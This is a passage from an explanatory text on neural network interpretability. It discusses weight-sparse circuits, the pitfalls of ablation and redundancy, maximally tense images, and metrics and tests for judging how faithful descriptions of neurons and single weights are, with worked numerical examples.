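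They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still do the task with all other nodes fixed at their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models, whose weights are mostly non-zero) that predicted code equally well.

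The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One hidden unit is positive for both single and double opening marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Even in this simple case, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the explanation omits 32. The omitted connections make little difference on this task, but they may matter on other text.

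Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also object to the amount of computation and warn that fidelity may be lost.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' "true computations". The search looks for a small set of nodes that can do the task, but the full model may do it in another way.

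### Redundant inputs

Suppose a unit's two inputs come from two thermometers that always agree. Many pairs of weights then give the same net input on all the data. If both inputs are 1, three of these pairs give:

| Weights | Contributions | Net input | Without the first input | Without the second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | +2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | +1 and +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
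| 5 and −3 | +5 and −3 | 2 | −3 | 5 |

All three pairs of weights fit the data equally well, though a penalty on large weights during training would favour 1 and 1. The second thermometer could therefore suppress the unit after one training run and promote it after another. The total contribution is +2 in all three cases, so reporting a joint contribution for strongly correlated inputs is safer.

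Redundancy can also make an important unit look useless when we remove it. Suppose unit A has an activation of 1 and contributes +2 to a later unit. Unit B is a ReLU unit that receives +1 from the input and −1 from A, so it is off whenever A is on. If we remove A, B turns on with an activation of 1 and contributes +2 through a weight of 2. The later unit's net input doesn't change, even though A had supplied all of it. Removing only B doesn't change it either, because B was already off. The net input falls by 2 only if we remove both.

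Here the contributions are right and the removal test is misleading. We can fix the test by removing the two units together, or by holding B at 0 while removing A. Hanna and Ameisen similarly held other features fixed in their study of "a" and "an". But it is often unclear which units to group. A layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so testing them all soon becomes impractical.

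In one circuit, Gao and colleagues removed by hand a few nodes that seemed to duplicate others and scaled up the ones that remained. They warn that this can hide superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. Two nodes that look like duplicates on one task may do different things on another.

### Ablation and its weakness

The usual way to check an explanation is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring what changes. Gao and colleagues tested a circuit in two ways. When they kept the circuit and replaced everything else with average activations, the model could still do the task. When they removed the circuit and kept everything else, performance was much worse. An explanation should pass both tests, because the whole network would pass the first without explaining anything, and a unit that every task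 depends on would pass the second even if it had no specific role in handling quotation marks.

The main weakness of ablation is that it can put the network in a state that no real input produces. The two thermometers always agree, so setting one to 0 while the other reads 30 creates a combination that never occurred in training. In the noise example, if the signal always lies between −1 and 1 and the noise is 3, removing the second input gives a net input between 2 and 4. Later units may respond to such values in ways that have little to do with their normal behaviour.

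The result also depends on the replacement value, just as a contribution depends on its reference. Zero is far outside the range of a sender whose activation always lies between 4 and 6. An average can also be a value the sender never takes. For example, a sender that is always either −1 or +1 may have an average of 0. Copying an activation from another real input avoids this problem, but the copied value may not fit with the other activations.

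Gao and colleagues accept that replacement with averages is an imperfect test. They think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference. The patch test of Kindermans and colleagues has a similar weakness. Photographs rarely contain flat squares of colour, so some of the classifier's loss of confidence may come from the altered image being unusual.

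We can also check an explanation without altering the network, by using it to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that determines whether a Python list is closed with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the detector's value over all the preceding tokens. A high average indicates a nested list, which needs two closing brackets. Suppose the detector is 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. One opening bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2. But two among 20 tokens also give 0.1, so the circuit should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two.

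The full model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The full model also closed a simple list with two brackets when a comment earlier in the code contained unmatched opening brackets. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the explanation predicted errors that the researchers might not otherwise have looked for, and they produced those errors by changing only the text.

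### Suppression that strong activations don't reveal

Many explanations of a unit start from the inputs that activate it most. These inputs tend to contain little that suppresses the unit, so they rarely show what its negative connections are for. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that looking instead at the inputs that give the unit its lowest net input is misleading for ReLU units. A ReLU outputs 0 whether its net input is −1 or −100, so an extremely low value has no benefit for the network over a slightly negative one.

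People also find such images hard to interpret. In an experiment with InceptionV1, an image classifier, Hamblin and colleagues showed participants six images that strongly excited a feature, then asked them to pick, from nine other images, the one that excited it most and the one that inhibited it most. Participants could identify the inhibiting image for features in the first layer, where it often looked like the exciting images with the colours reversed, but not for features in later layers.

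Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for maximally tense images, which strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. They give the example of a banana detector that has to ignore ducks' bills. With made-up numbers, such a unit might receive:

| Image | Positive contributions | Negative contributions | Net input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +8 | −1 | 7 | 7 |
| Duck's bill | +6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
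| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit gives the same output for the duck's bill and the wall, but only the bill shows what the negative connections do. Without them, the unit would respond to the bill almost as strongly as to the banana.

To find tense images, Hamblin and colleagues calculate activation × slope for each unit in an earlier layer, then add up the positive and negative products separately. They select images with large totals of both signs and a net input near zero. They also compared the sum of all the products with the real scores for 20 classes. The sums matched closely when calculated from most of the hidden layers, but poorly when calculated from the pixels.

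Hamblin and colleagues applied the method to a unit in InceptionV1 that detects curves. In some tense images, a curve at the preferred angle excites the unit and a curve at another angle, elsewhere in the image, inhibits it. In others, the excitation and inhibition come from the same place, so a heat map can't separate them. For these images, they generated two new images, one exaggerating the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

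Superposition can also produce opposing contributions without any meaningful suppression. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to calculate the absolute values of six numbers, which takes 12 hidden units to do exactly. Each input affected only its own output when the network had 12 units, but with 10, 8 or 6, the inputs had to share units. Each input then also sent positive and negative contributions to unrelated outputs, where they largely cancelled, so a reader would see tension between unrelated inputs and outputs.

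One warning sign is that the same image is tense for many different units. Hamblin and colleagues checked 20 random units in each of several layers of InceptionV1. The most exciting images were nearly all different from unit to unit, but units shared more of their tense images in deeper layers. Much of the apparent suppression in those layers may therefore be the network cancelling its own interference.

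### How much of a unit the words cover

A description in words usually comes from the strongest activations as well. To find out how much of a neuron's work these account for, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time. They recorded how much the accuracy and the prediction error changed on each image of a standard test set, and averaged the two changes to get the channel's causal effect on that image. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the channel:

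| Most activating images | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% by activation matters about seven times as much as an average one, but these images are so rare that they account for very little of the total effect. One popular method bases its descriptions on only the top 15 images, or 0.03%. The strongest activations matter more in later layers, where the top 10% of images account for 39% of the effect, compared with 12% in the first layer.

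Replacing activations with zero probably spreads the effect more widely. If a channel is moderately active on most images, setting it to zero affects all of them, including many where its activation was typical. Replacing each activation with the channel's average would leave those images almost unaffected and might give the strongest activations a larger share of the effect.

A neuron's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. One ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. Labeling it "snow" based on its top images would leave out this second response.

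Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. Their description of the snow neuron begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If an image has a 90% probability of containing skis and a 10% probability of containing a sled, these terms predict an activation of about 2.5.

The descriptions can be tested by simulation. A second model estimates how likely each concept is to be present in new images, and the description, a weighted sum of concepts, turns these estimates into predicted activations. The score is either the correlation between the predicted and real activations or the effect on the network of replacing the real activations with the predicted ones. On the second measure, the weighted sums scored more than three times as high as earlier descriptions. The model that scores a description should differ from the one that helped to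 write it, because otherwise the same error about a concept could affect both the description and its score.

### Which scores can we trust?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, collected 18 measures for scoring neuron descriptions and asked whether each one can distinguish a correct description from one that is too narrow or too broad. Their example is a neuron that activates on pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

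| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of the activating images that fit the description, so for a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet". Precision is the share of the images fitting the description that activate the neuron, so "dog" and "cat" also get a perfect score. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one, and it is the only one of the three measures that scores "pet" above the other descriptions.

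Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The Missing Labels Test starts with a correct description and randomly removes the label from half of the inputs it applies to. The Extra Labels Test randomly adds the label to wrong inputs until twice as many have it. Either change should lower the description's score by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passes if this happens for over 90% of neurons in both tests, both with real neurons from image and language models and with simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

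Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over many cut-offs). These are some of the results for real neurons:

| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
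| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

The failure of recall matters most in practice because researchers often test a description by showing people a neuron's most activating inputs and asking whether it fits, which measures only recall. A description as vague as "animal" could pass this test.

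Most of the other failures occur because neurons tend to be active on few inputs. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, and a description applies to those 10 and to 10 others. Half of the description's positive predictions are wrong, but its accuracy is 99.9% because it correctly predicts that the neuron is inactive on the remaining 9,980 inputs. Its IoU is only 50%.

The last row of the table covers a common shortcut for language models. To save computation, researchers calculate the correlation on a sample of half highly activating inputs and half random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. Correlation passes both tests on a representative sample, but it behaves more like recall when the sample contains so many strong activations.

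They also scored descriptions of neurons with known functions, such as output units that each stand for one class, and checked whether correct descriptions ranked above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87 and AUPRC with 0.84. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation on the shortcut sample scored 0.66. Cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, a weakness that these tests don't detect.

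A measure can pass the tests and still be insufficient, because all 18 measures compare a description with the inputs that activate a neuron. Even a perfect score doesn't show what the neuron promotes or suppresses. Learning that requires testing the neuron's effects, for example with ADAG's steering.

### Testing a description of one connection

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test descriptions against effects instead of activations, and for single weights instead of whole neurons. They set one weight to zero and find the tokens at which the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short rules, in Python, for when the weight matters. To score a rule, they remove the weight's contribution everywhere and restore it only where the rule applies:

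recovery = 1 − (error with the weight restored where the rule applies − normal error) / (error without the weight − normal error)

The inverse score uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the rule does not apply. Suppose the normal error is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the error only to 2.009, the inverse score is 0.1. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse score is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

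For one weight in a sparse model, the rule that the current token is "import" or "from" had a recovery of 100% and an inverse score of 0%. In the same model, one neuron responds mainly to numbers and has only nine non-zero incoming weights. Different weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, a distinction that the label "detects digits" would omit. Another neuron, in a sparse model trained on short stories, has promoting connections for verbs of speech and suppressing connections for verbs about mental states.

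Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested the rules on text that the language model had not seen. Under the strict test, the average score over ten new samples of text had to be reliably high. These are the percentages of sampled non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rules | One new sample | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
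| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, about one weight in eight in Pythia-70m seemed to have a clear role that a rule could describe, but almost none of these rules passed the strict test. With 100 attempts per weight, some rule will often fit one sample of text by chance. Far more of the rules for the sparse models passed, which supports the claim that sparse training makes single connections easier to explain, although most of the non-zero weights in those models still had no rule that passed.

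The pass rates depend partly on which language model writes the rules. Switching to a different one changed them by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models by pass rate stayed the same. The rules can only refer to nearby tokens, so a weight that matters whenever the text mentions a person would count as unexplained, even if its role is simple. A rule that passes describes when a connection matters but not what it computes.
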